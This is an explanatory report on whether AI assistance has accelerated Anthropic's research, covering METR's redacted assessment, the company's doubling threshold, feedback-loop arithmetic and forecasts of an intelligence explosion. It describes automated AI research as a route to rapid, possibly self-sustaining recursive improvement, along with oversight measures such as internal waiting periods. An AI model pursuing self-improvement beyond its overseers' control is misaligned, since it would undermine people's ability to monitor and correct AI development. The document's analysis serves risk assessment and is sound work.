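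Brinsa (2026) writes in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that METR had more access than it expected, but neither asked for nor received the chance to try the unreleased models itself. Anthropic could decline individual requests, and midway through it dropped a planned check of how it divides its computing power between capabilities and safety.

METR submitted a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic could remove any non-public information before publication. Anthropic cut most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, including estimates of algorithmic progress and details of possible bottlenecks. METR could still state its main conclusions and say where they depended on missing evidence, but it concedes that the public has to rely on its judgement more than METR would like.

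### What the doubling rests on

METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast in October 2026 as between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times. The team had expected a smaller speedup, because research runs into diminishing returns and depends on growing computing power, so a large acceleration would require some other input to grow very fast. Most, but not all, of the team reached this conclusion.

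The main public evidence is the AECI. Anthropic's scores on it have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before (95 per cent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

If the old pace was the 13.6 points a year of Anthropic's trend line, 1.9 times that pace would add about 26 points in a year. A jump the size of Mythos Preview's, followed by a return to the old pace, would add about 19, so one such jump isn't enough to explain METR's result.

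The scores of unreleased models make it hard to argue that the only change was a single step at Mythos Preview. The blogger thezvi points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that one could still argue this from the public models alone. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* lists three unreleased models, which METR calls Models 2, 3 and 4, whose training ended between July and October 2026. METR dated models by when most employees could use them, which puts released and unreleased ones on the same timeline. Anthropic's system card (a document published with a new model) for Claude Haiku 5.5 had given a speed-up of 1.7 times, and Infobae reports that METR's figure is higher because it includes newer models.

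The interval of 1.5 to 2.8 covers error in each model's score but not uncertainty about which models to include. Other assumptions about how difficulty is spread across benchmark tasks give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and Brinsa notes that most of these assumptions fit the data about equally well. When METR included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) also lists this result among the main limitations. According to Bot Mutiny, METR says the gap may exist because the scores of Anthropic's earlier models were too low or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than those of its competitors.

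The comparison may also overstate the speed-up because, as METR acknowledges, Anthropic may have progressed unusually slowly before late 2025. If a more typical pace were a third faster than Anthropic's was then, at about 18 points a year, the newer pace of 26 points a year would be only 1.4 times as fast. METR also warns that the AECI leans towards tasks with checkable answers and that Anthropic's models are close to the top score on a growing number of its benchmarks.

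However, METR also saw signs that some growth rates had risen again recently, and evidence that the AECI has sometimes understated how much a model's real-world impact grew. The public data make some acceleration likely but don't establish a doubling. METR's confidence in the doubling comes partly from evidence that isn't public.

### Why METR credits AI with most of it

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute didn't cause the acceleration. Anthropic's training compute was still growing, but no faster than before. If compute's contribution to progress stayed the same, progress from all other sources must have sped up by a larger factor than overall progress did.

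In the calibration by Cunningham and colleagues, growing compute adds about 10 ECI points a year and better algorithms add about 7. Raising the total of 17 by a factor of 1.9 would bring it to about 32. If compute still added 10, algorithms would have to add about 22, or roughly three times as much as before. METR saw Anthropic's own estimates of algorithmic progress, which could confirm or refute such an increase, but those estimates are redacted.

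So something other than training compute must explain the acceleration. METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80 per cent of it as of October 2026, with substantial uncertainty, and that other causes played a large role in late 2025. 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* summarises the reasoning: hiring, new data or a research breakthrough may have started the acceleration but can't explain why it has lasted so long.

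This argument is incomplete, because a burst of hiring can keep speeding up research for a year or more as new people learn the work, and a breakthrough can change the pace lastingly, as in Epoch AI's example of reasoning models. Anthropic's staff disagreed about how much of the acceleration came from AI. One researcher told METR that people used to skip experiments that took a day or two to set up and now try far more ideas. Another said hiring was probably the biggest factor. METR may have had better reasons for its 80 per cent figure, but Anthropic removed most of them from the public version.

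Staff voting by emoji in the October Slack polls reported a twelvefold uplift from Anthropic's most capable internal model. This was double the uplift they had reported a few months earlier from Claude Mythos 5.

Even if the twelvefold figure were accurate, it would be consistent with a doubled pace of progress. If staff count for a third of research effort and chips for the rest, as in the earlier calibration, making staff 12 times as productive raises research effort by only about 2.3 times (the cube root of 12). By the same formula, going from sixfold to twelvefold raises effort by about a quarter, so the productivity gains reported in polls could double again with a much smaller effect on the pace of progress.

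AI mostly contributes by assisting people. METR understood that AI can't yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training entirely on its own, though Anthropic's researchers described "signs of life" that this might soon change. This fits models of a loop that includes people, in which progress can speed up long before full automation. In its review of Anthropic's February risk report, METR had criticised the company for overlooking this possibility.

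METR saw no significant bottleneck in algorithms, training compute, experiment compute or data that would stop progress within the next 12 months. It isn't confident in this because its view changed several times as more information arrived. It also saw no strongly diminishing returns, and concludes that there is a significant risk of still faster acceleration. But an improvement loop can be too weak to sustain itself even when no single input is scarce.

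### Anthropic's reply and its critics

Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic and its responsible scaling officer, largely agreed with METR. In a post reprinted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he confirmed that AI was making the company's research faster but said the size of the effect was hard to determine. He acknowledged that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but defended them, saying the details are commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster. He promised a report with Anthropic's own analysis.

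The roadmap argument is stronger for some of the missing evidence than for the rest. A description of which techniques worked could help a competitor. A yearly growth rate for algorithmic efficiency, or a breakdown of how much hiring, data and AI each contributed to the acceleration, would probably help less, although a competitor could use either to decide where to invest. Brinsa objects that the public got the conclusion late and without the evidence. thezvi would have liked fewer redactions but accepts them in exchange for the access, and wants Congress to see the full version.

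According to thezvi, METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration, and Ryan Greenblatt had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. METR therefore had no obvious wish to find a doubling. But it relied on Anthropic for nearly all its data, and it notes that it could lose future access to companies if it criticises redactions.

### Has Anthropic crossed its own threshold?

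Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold at the point where AI-assisted research doubles the pace of progress. According to 80,000 Hours, the company plans that by then it will have made its models much harder to steal and will be monitoring AI development inside the company. Since August, people have disputed whether it has reached that threshold.

In the public version of its August risk report, Anthropic stated that AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa, the private version gave a central estimate just below two, which Anthropic thought was more likely too high than too low, though it still found it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. METR calculated a figure of 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators. In September, Anthropic reported that it had found no sustained doubling it could attribute to AI.

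| Estimate of how much faster Anthropic is progressing | Multiple of the earlier pace |
|---|---|
| System card for Claude Opus 5.5 | at least 1.5 |
| System card for Claude Haiku 5.5 | about 1.7 |
| One indicator in the private August report, as METR calculated it | 1.97 |
| METR, AECI scores including unreleased models | 1.9 |
| METR, the same with all developers' models | 1.4 |
| METR, overall judgement | about 2 |

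These estimates are close enough together that the answer depends on exactly what the threshold counts. If the pace has doubled and AI accounts for 80 per cent of the increase, AI alone has raised it to about 1.8 times the old pace, which is short of two. But AI was already giving researchers some help before October 2025, so its contribution would be larger when compared with a company that had no AI, and might reach two.

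In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), a companion to its main assessment, METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low. But METR also thought the models had plausibly already crossed the threshold, and said that the public report "overall understates" the acceleration under way at the time. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but describes the investigation as her colleagues' work, said that, from her reading of the assessment and Anthropic's policy, the company appeared to have already crossed the threshold.

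Anthropic then changed its position within days. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) traces the change through the company's stock market listing documents. An amended prospectus warned that the company "may imminently meet" the threshold, and a second amendment, filed on 10 November, stated that the company had met it. The system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, dated 9 November, had said that the model didn't meet the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain".

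The two statements are compatible. Anthropic explained in the filing that it based its determination on its overall rate of progress and on what it expects from future models, not on what it has observed in current ones. That may be the right approach to early warning, since a company that waits for proof could get it too late to act. But the announcement is therefore mostly a forecast, and adds little to METR's evidence about the present pace.

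### What a doubled pace implies about the loop

Even if AI alone had exactly doubled the pace of progress, that would not show whether the loop sustains itself. The pace could stay at the new level, fall back or keep rising, like the paths in the first section that start out the same. The Jones equation gives rough numbers for these cases.

At Anthropic, outside inputs are still growing. The company hires people and buys chips, which would produce progress even without help from AI. Suppose the loop strength is 0.5. Every 1 per cent of progress that comes from outside inputs then brings another 0.5 per cent through AI, which brings another 0.25 per cent, and so on. The total is 2 per cent. In general:

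lasting pace = pace without AI's help ÷ (1 − loop strength)

A loop strength of 0.5 therefore doubles the pace for as long as outside inputs keep growing at their usual rate. METR's range of 1.3 to 3 times corresponds to loop strengths of about 0.23 to 0.67, if AI caused all the acceleration and the pace has settled. The earlier calibration's loop strength of 0.56 implies a lasting pace of about 2.3 times, close to METR's estimate. Both numbers are rough, so the agreement may be a coincidence.

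METR's result is harder to reconcile with Naam's view that the loop is five to ten times too weak, because such a loop would raise the pace by only 11 to 25 per cent. If METR's central estimates are right, the loop at Anthropic is stronger than that. At the low end of METR's range, if AI is responsible for 80 per cent of the speed-up, AI would raise the pace by 24 per cent, which is still consistent with Naam's view.

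These calculations assume that the pace has already settled, which METR can't confirm. The following table describes a company whose algorithmic progress has doubled in speed. In this example, outside inputs triple research effort every year, the return to research is 1, and doubling the effort doubles the pace of research.

| Why the pace has doubled | Now | Six months later | A year later |
|---|---|---|---|
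| AI doubled research effort once and adds nothing more | 2 | 1.4 | 1.2 |
| Loop strength of 0.5, already settled | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Loop strength of 0.75, one year after the feedback began | 2 | 2.5 | 3 |
| Loop strength of 1 | 2 | 3.5 | 6 |

In the first row, the pace fades because faster progress uses up the easier improvements sooner, so a fixed amount of help from AI can't sustain a doubled pace. Research effort used to triple each year to keep efficiency tripling. If efficiency now grows ninefold a year, effort must too, and AI has to supply the extra factor of three every year. A one-time doubling of effort would have averaged about 1.5 times the old pace over its first year, which is the bottom of METR's interval. This suggests that the contribution from AI, or from some other input, kept growing after October 2025.

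In the third row, the pace keeps rising for years but eventually settles at four times its original level. If the company stopped hiring and buying chips, its progress would slow. A company could therefore see AI speed up its research year after year without the acceleration being self-sustaining. Only the last row reaches the threshold, and even there the pace would hold steady rather than rise if outside inputs stopped growing.

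The numbers exclude delays and are based on a fixed loop strength, although that strength probably rises as models improve and may fall as bottlenecks tighten. METR's finding that AI's share of the acceleration grew during the year is consistent with a strengthening loop. But the pace could also have stayed constant while AI's contribution grew and the effect of a hiring burst or a breakthrough wore off.

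### Measurements that would separate the cases

More AECI scores would slowly help distinguish between the table's rows. With the old pace of 13.6 points a year as the baseline, and if all progress followed the table, scores would rise about 11 points in the next six months under the first row, about 14 under the second and about 15 under the third. Mythos Preview and Opus 4.7 differed by almost 5 points relative to the same trend line, so a single model's score couldn't show which row was right. After a year, the first three rows would be about 7 points apart, which is probably enough to distinguish them if the benchmarks haven't become too easy by then.

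The growth of algorithmic efficiency, separated from training compute, would be more informative because the loop works by improving algorithms. Anthropic already has such estimates. If it published them with yearly figures for staff and experiment compute, readers could see whether the acceleration is larger than growth in these outside inputs can explain. Figures for each stage of training would also help. If AI had sped up one stage enormously and the others hardly at all, a temporary spurt would be more likely than a lasting acceleration.

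Anthropic has also created something close to an experiment. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, disclosed in an essay of 30 November that the company now keeps every new model that advances the frontier out of research on future models for 14 days. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports that safety work is exempt, so safety teams get each new model two weeks before capabilities teams. Comparing how much each group's output changes when it gets the model would estimate how much the model adds to research. Two weeks is short for research, and the groups do different work, but Anthropic could repeat the comparison with each new model. Amodei wants Congress to require a wait of 60 to 90 days, which would make the comparison much clearer.

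A longer wait would also weaken the loop being measured. If each model has to wait 90 days before it can help build the next, there can be at most four generations a year, however capable the models are. With a 14-day wait, the limit is 26, and training time matters far more.

According to the same essay, Anthropic has delayed the pre-training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve its security and alignment. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay and that the company will extend it if it isn't satisfied by January. If the AECI flattens in early 2027, the delay will be one obvious explanation, so the flattening alone won't show that AI's effect on research is fading. Researchers would have to compare progress per month of active research, or look at a company that kept to its usual schedule. But nobody has published an assessment of another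 company as detailed as METR's of Anthropic.

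## Forecasts of how far an acceleration would go

Nobody has yet observed a laboratory in which AI does all the research, so estimates of how fast progress would then become, and when it would slow down, come from simulations, surveys and expert judgement. Most of these forecasts cover when AI will be able to do the research or how fast progress will be, and hardly any cover whether an acceleration would sustain itself.

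### The year after full automation

The most detailed forecast is a simulation by Davidson and Houlden, which Forethought published in August 2025. It begins when a company replaces each of its researchers with 30 AI systems that are equally capable and think 30 times as fast, giving it 900 times as much research labour. The simulation assumes that the company's stock of chips stays fixed from then on and that nobody pauses the work for safety checks or legal review. Davidson and Houlden ran it many times, drawing the uncertain inputs at random from the ranges below.

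| Input | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial speed-up of software progress | 2 times | 8 times | 32 times |
| Return to research after that | 0.4 | 1.2 | 3.6 |
| Distance to the limits of software, in years of progress at the recent pace | 6 | 11 | 16 |

The initial speed-up is far below 900 because researchers duplicate each other's work and experiments need chips. In a simple economic formula, 30 times as many researchers make progress 2.8 times faster, and if each also thinks 30 times faster, that is multiplied by 5.5, for a total of about 15. A survey of five AI researchers implied 10 or 28, depending on how the question was asked. Davidson and Houlden chose 8 as their middle value, lower than these estimates, partly because weaker AI systems would already have found some of the easy improvements.

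The estimate of the return to research starts at 1.4, the figure for computer vision. It doubles because better algorithms also make AI researchers more capable, and rises to about 4 when improvements made after pre-training are included. It then falls to 3 because experiment compute would stop growing, to 1.7 because researchers would have no larger scales of hardware to explore, and to 1.2 because returns would probably worsen before full automation arrived. These adjustments are mostly judgements, and they nearly cancel out. The return here counts labour alone, with chips fixed, so under full automation it equals the loop strength.

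Davidson and Houlden estimate the distance to the limits by comparing AI with the human brain. They assume that training the first fully automated researcher takes between a hundred and a million times as much computation as a human lifetime of learning. They estimate that improving on human learning adds another factor of ten thousand to ten billion. The brain gets little data for its size, for example, and people spend much of their lives learning things unrelated to AI research. Effective compute, which combines growth in computing power with gains from better algorithms, has recently risen about tenfold a year, so they count each factor of ten as a year of progress.

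In about 60 per cent of the simulation's runs, AI made more than three years of progress within one year, and in about 20 per cent it made more than ten. A year of progress here means a year of total AI progress at the recent pace, from both software and chips. Because software accounts for half of that progress in the simulation, three years' worth requires six years' worth of software gains.

### How the limit ends the acceleration

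In the simulation, the return to research falls by the same amount each time software doubles, and reaches zero at the limit. Progress stops accelerating when the return drops below one, which happens well before the limit. If it starts above one:

share of the distance over which progress accelerates = 1 − 1 ÷ starting return

The distance here is the number of doublings between the starting point and the limit. With a starting return of 1.2, progress accelerates for only a sixth of that distance. If the limit is eleven orders of magnitude away, the acceleration ends after a gain of about 70-fold. With a starting return of 2.4, progress accelerates for 58 per cent of the distance, and the acceleration ends after a gain of about 2.6 million-fold. In both cases the loop is self-sustaining at first, but the acceleration is temporary.

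With every input to the simulation at its middle value, automation makes software progress eight times faster at the start. The loop then raises the pace by only about another 30 per cent before progress starts to slow.

The 60 per cent result therefore isn't the probability of a self-sustaining acceleration. Suppose the initial speed-up is 16 and the return starts at 0.9, with the other inputs at their middle values. Progress slows from the first day, but the company still makes three years of progress in about nine months. With an initial speed-up of 2 and a return of 1.2, progress accelerates at first, but the same amount of progress takes about two and a half years. Davidson and Houlden also assume, as an input to the simulation, a chance of about 60 per cent that the pace rises after the initial jump.

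The assumed limits determine some of the results. No run can contain more than 16 years of progress, so the conclusion that a year's progress won't be 30 times the usual amount follows from that assumption. Davidson and Houlden make an exception to this conclusion for a radically new kind of AI, which their model leaves out. In four runs out of ten, the limit is less than ten years of progress away, so the chance of more than ten years of progress in one year could not exceed 60 per cent, whatever the other inputs were.

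Davidson and Houlden acknowledge that returns might stay high until very near the limit, or collapse early if further gains need enormous experiments. They also assume that labour and experiment compute have an elasticity of substitution of one. If the two are complements, the fixed stock of chips could stop the acceleration long before software reached its limits. In a version where AI's help builds up gradually before full automation, the chance of more than ten years of progress in one year rises to 32 per cent. That version also assumes a higher initial return and more distant limits, so the increase doesn't show that a gradual start makes a large acceleration more likely. They call the model a back-of-the-envelope calculation and put little faith in its exact numbers.

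### A tenfold pace if nothing gets in the way

A simpler calculation appears in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, September 2026), whose authors include Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki and Anthropic's Jack Clark. The paper uses "intelligence explosion" in the looser sense, to mean an AI-driven acceleration that compresses years of advances into months or less.

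One forecast applies estimates of the return to research from three fields of AI, with central values between 1.2 and 1.9, to a fully automated laboratory. Using the averages for the Jones equation (λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01), each doubling of software takes about 76 per cent as long as the one before. If the first takes four and a half months, nine doublings take about 17 months. Progress is then ten times as fast as at the start, and a year's worth at today's pace takes about five weeks.

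Unlike the Forethought simulation, this calculation has no initial jump, so the loop produces all the acceleration. It also leaves out the limits of software and any shortage of chips or data. These omissions matter a great deal, because if AI labour had half the weight in research effort, as it does in the simulation, a return of 1.4 would give a loop strength of 0.7, and the same equation would predict a slowdown.

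Chan and colleagues discuss most of these problems. The 90 per cent intervals for two of the three fields include values below one, and the data come from years when computing power was growing fast, which probably inflates the estimated return. They also accept that the return must eventually fall below one. They give no probability for an explosion and call the evidence preliminary and sometimes mixed.

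The paper's many eminent authors show that people inside and outside the AI companies take the possibility seriously, but the paper does not independently confirm the earlier work. Davidson and Eth are among its authors, and it cites Cunningham and colleagues for its statement that AI's productivity gains haven't reached the threshold but are probably approaching it. The rough calibration by Cunningham and colleagues put the gain at 9 per cent per ECI point, against a threshold of 15 per cent.

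### When AI could do the research

Jack Clark's forecast is about automation, though it is often quoted in discussions of an intelligence explosion. In *Import AI 455*, Clark (2026) put the chance of "no-human-involved AI R&D" by the end of 2028 at 60 per cent or more. By this he meant a system that "could plausibly autonomously build its own successor". He gave 30 per cent for 2027, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic co-founder maps out how recursive AI improvement could outpace the humans*.

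Axios reported a chance of more than 60 per cent that a model would be "fully training its successor", under the headline "Intelligence explosion". Clark had forecast only that a model would be able to do this. The headline also implies faster progress, but a model could build its successor without doing so any faster than people do.

Clark's argument is consistent with that. He thinks most AI research is methodical engineering, so AI systems with few original ideas could still advance the field, though more slowly than creative ones. The evidence he lists is mostly about how well AI systems do separate parts of the research. On PostTrainBench, which tests how well AI agents can train small language models after pre-training, the best agents scored 25 to 28 per cent by April 2026, while versions trained by human researchers scored 51 per cent.

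At about the same time, Ryan Greenblatt put the chance of full automation of AI research by the end of 2028 at a little under 30 per cent, up from about 15 per cent, in Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*. He described his guesses as unstable. His question differs slightly from Clark's, because a system that can build a successor might still be worse than people at some of the research. But the gap between his estimate and Clark's 60 per cent probably also reflects disagreement about how much of research is engineering.

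Chan and colleagues tentatively project that by mid-2028, AI systems could automate research projects lasting several months if METR's time horizon keeps doubling about every three months. This extrapolation of task length assumes that success on METR's tasks carries over to research, where results are often much harder to check.

### What 25 researchers said

For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), Field, Douglas and Krueger invited 182 researchers and interviewed 25 in August and September 2025. Eleven of the 25 worked or had worked at frontier AI companies, and nine were academics. Twenty named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI, many of them because it would speed up all the other dangers. This is a judgement about how much is at stake, not an estimate of how likely an intelligence explosion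 is.

Semafor made the result sound more like a forecast. Its article *Research and development of new AI could soon be undertaken by AI* (2026) reported that all but two of the 25 interviewees said automating AI research could lead to an intelligence explosion. In the paper, all but two were comfortable discussing or speculating about an explosion as a natural consequence of automation, and only two clearly dismissed the idea that AI could recursively improve itself. But 16 of the 25 also expressed doubts about explosive growth because of limits on computing power, data or AI's ability to judge research ideas. Several people must therefore have accepted that an explosion was possible while doubting that it would happen.

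The interviewers' definition also combines several questions. It describes AI that builds better AI faster each time, "resulting in exponential growth", until the process no longer needs people. Someone could agree with the part about automation but not the part about speed. Exponential growth has a constant percentage rate, so it isn't an acceleration by the stricter standard economists use.

The sample wasn't random. Ten participants came through personal contacts and recommendations, and seven had published on the subject or on AI tools for research. Most researchers at frontier companies saw a fairly clear path to automated research, while academics more often expected major obstacles. Company researchers see the newest systems first, but some noted that "deep believers" often join their companies from academia. More sceptical participants pointed out that the companies have an incentive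 to exaggerate what their systems can do.

### Forecasts of speed

In a pilot survey (METR, August 2025), METR and the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed eight people with experience of AI research or AI forecasting and ten superforecasters, who have excellent records in general forecasting contests. Participants estimated the chance that effective compute would grow by as large a factor in some two-year period before 2029 as it had in the six years from 2018 to 2024, which would be a threefold acceleration. The median estimate was 20 per cent among the experts and 8 per cent among the superforecasters.

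Because effective compute includes computing power, a sudden rise in spending on chips could count towards a "yes" without any help from AI. Both groups thought that unlikely and expected the fastest gains to come from improvements made after pre-training. A temporary spurt would still be enough for a "yes", because the question is only about whether progress will be fast for two years.

The participants also gave conditional forecasts. If AI did better than human researchers on open-ended projects lasting a month, the median forecasts were 20.5 per cent for the experts and 18 per cent for the superforecasters. If a panel of experts agreed that AI could replace human researchers, the expert participants thought a threefold acceleration would be more likely than not, but some superforecasters were much more sceptical. With so few participants, one or two different answers could change these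 medians a lot.

The question is still open, but 20 per cent now looks low. Epoch AI's index rose about 90 per cent faster after April 2024 than before, and METR later found that the rise in Anthropic's scores had sped up by a further factor of 1.9 since October 2025. Multiplying the two gives about 3.6 times the pace before April 2024, or about 2.7 times with METR's lower figure for all developers. This is a crude check, because an index point may not always represent the same growth in effective compute. The pace would also have to last two years, but the Anthropic data cover only one.

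Greenblatt's forecast for 2026 also looks too low. He reportedly expected a speed-up of 1.15 to 1.3 times, whereas METR estimated that Anthropic's pace in October was about twice its earlier level, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times. The low end of that range equals the top of his, and the two figures aren't strictly comparable, because METR's covers acceleration from all causes, at a single company and on well-specified tasks. But AI's share of the increase would by itself raise the pace about 1.8 times, which is still well above what he expected.

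Greenblatt's low forecast was consistent with his view of productivity. Todd reports that Greenblatt estimated that AI had really made Anthropic's staff around 1.6 times as productive, when they reported 4 times. By the conversion in Redwood Research's essay on the fourfold claim, AI would have to make staff about 4.2 times as productive to speed up progress 1.8 times. Greenblatt's estimate could still have been right in the spring if later models helped much more. Otherwise, either he underestimated how much AI was helping or the conversion gives too little weight to researchers' time.

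Progress that is faster than estimated doesn't show that the loop is self-sustaining, because even a loop too weak to sustain itself, with a strength of 0.5, is enough to double the pace permanently. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) writes that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year. One year of faster progress can't show whether it compounds. Other forecasters have moved in the same direction. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) cites a November update from the AI Futures Project, the group behind the *AI 2027* scenario, titled "Looks Like the Intelligence Explosion Will Happen in 2027 After All".

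### Putting the forecasts together

These forecasts are easier to compare by the question each one answers.

| Forecast | Question | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Clark | Will AI be able to build its own successor by the end of 2028? | 60% or more |
| Redwood Research | Will AI research be fully automated by the end of 2028? | a little under 30% |
| METR's pilot | Will effective compute grow three times as fast for two years before 2029? | 20% (experts), 8% (superforecasters) |
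| Forethought | After full automation, will AI make more than three years of progress in one? | about 60% |
| Chan and colleagues | How fast would progress become after full automation if the return stayed high? | ten times faster in 1.5 years |

None of the answers is a probability that acceleration would sustain itself. The nearest thing is Forethought's assumption about the starting return.

Multiplying Forethought's 60 per cent forecast for speed by the two automation forecasts for 2028 gives a chance of roughly 17 to 36 per cent that full automation arrives by then and produces more than three years of progress within a year. For more than ten years of progress, the range is about 6 to 12 per cent. This assumes that the forecasters mean the same thing by automation, which is doubtful. The system Clark forecasts might only match a human team, whereas the company in Forethought's forecast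 starts with 900 times its former labour.

The simulation also assumes that nobody slows the work down. Anthropic has already begun to slow its own work, with its 14-day wait and its postponed training run, so the combined figures are closer to estimates of what the technology would allow than of what companies will do.

Such calculations show which missing measurements would matter most. If a company published how much of its research effort comes from labour and how much from chips, the range of estimates for the return to research would narrow. No laboratory can yet measure how far software is from its limits, so the chance of ten years' progress in one year will remain largely a guess.

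Conditional forecasts also show what evidence would change forecasters' minds. The superforecasters in METR's pilot would raise their estimate from 8 to 18 per cent if AI outperformed people on month-long, open-ended research. When Kirgis and colleagues gave agents two research questions of roughly that kind in 2026, the graders rejected both of the resulting papers. Repeating that experiment on a larger scale with each new generation of models would test directly whether AI meets that condition.
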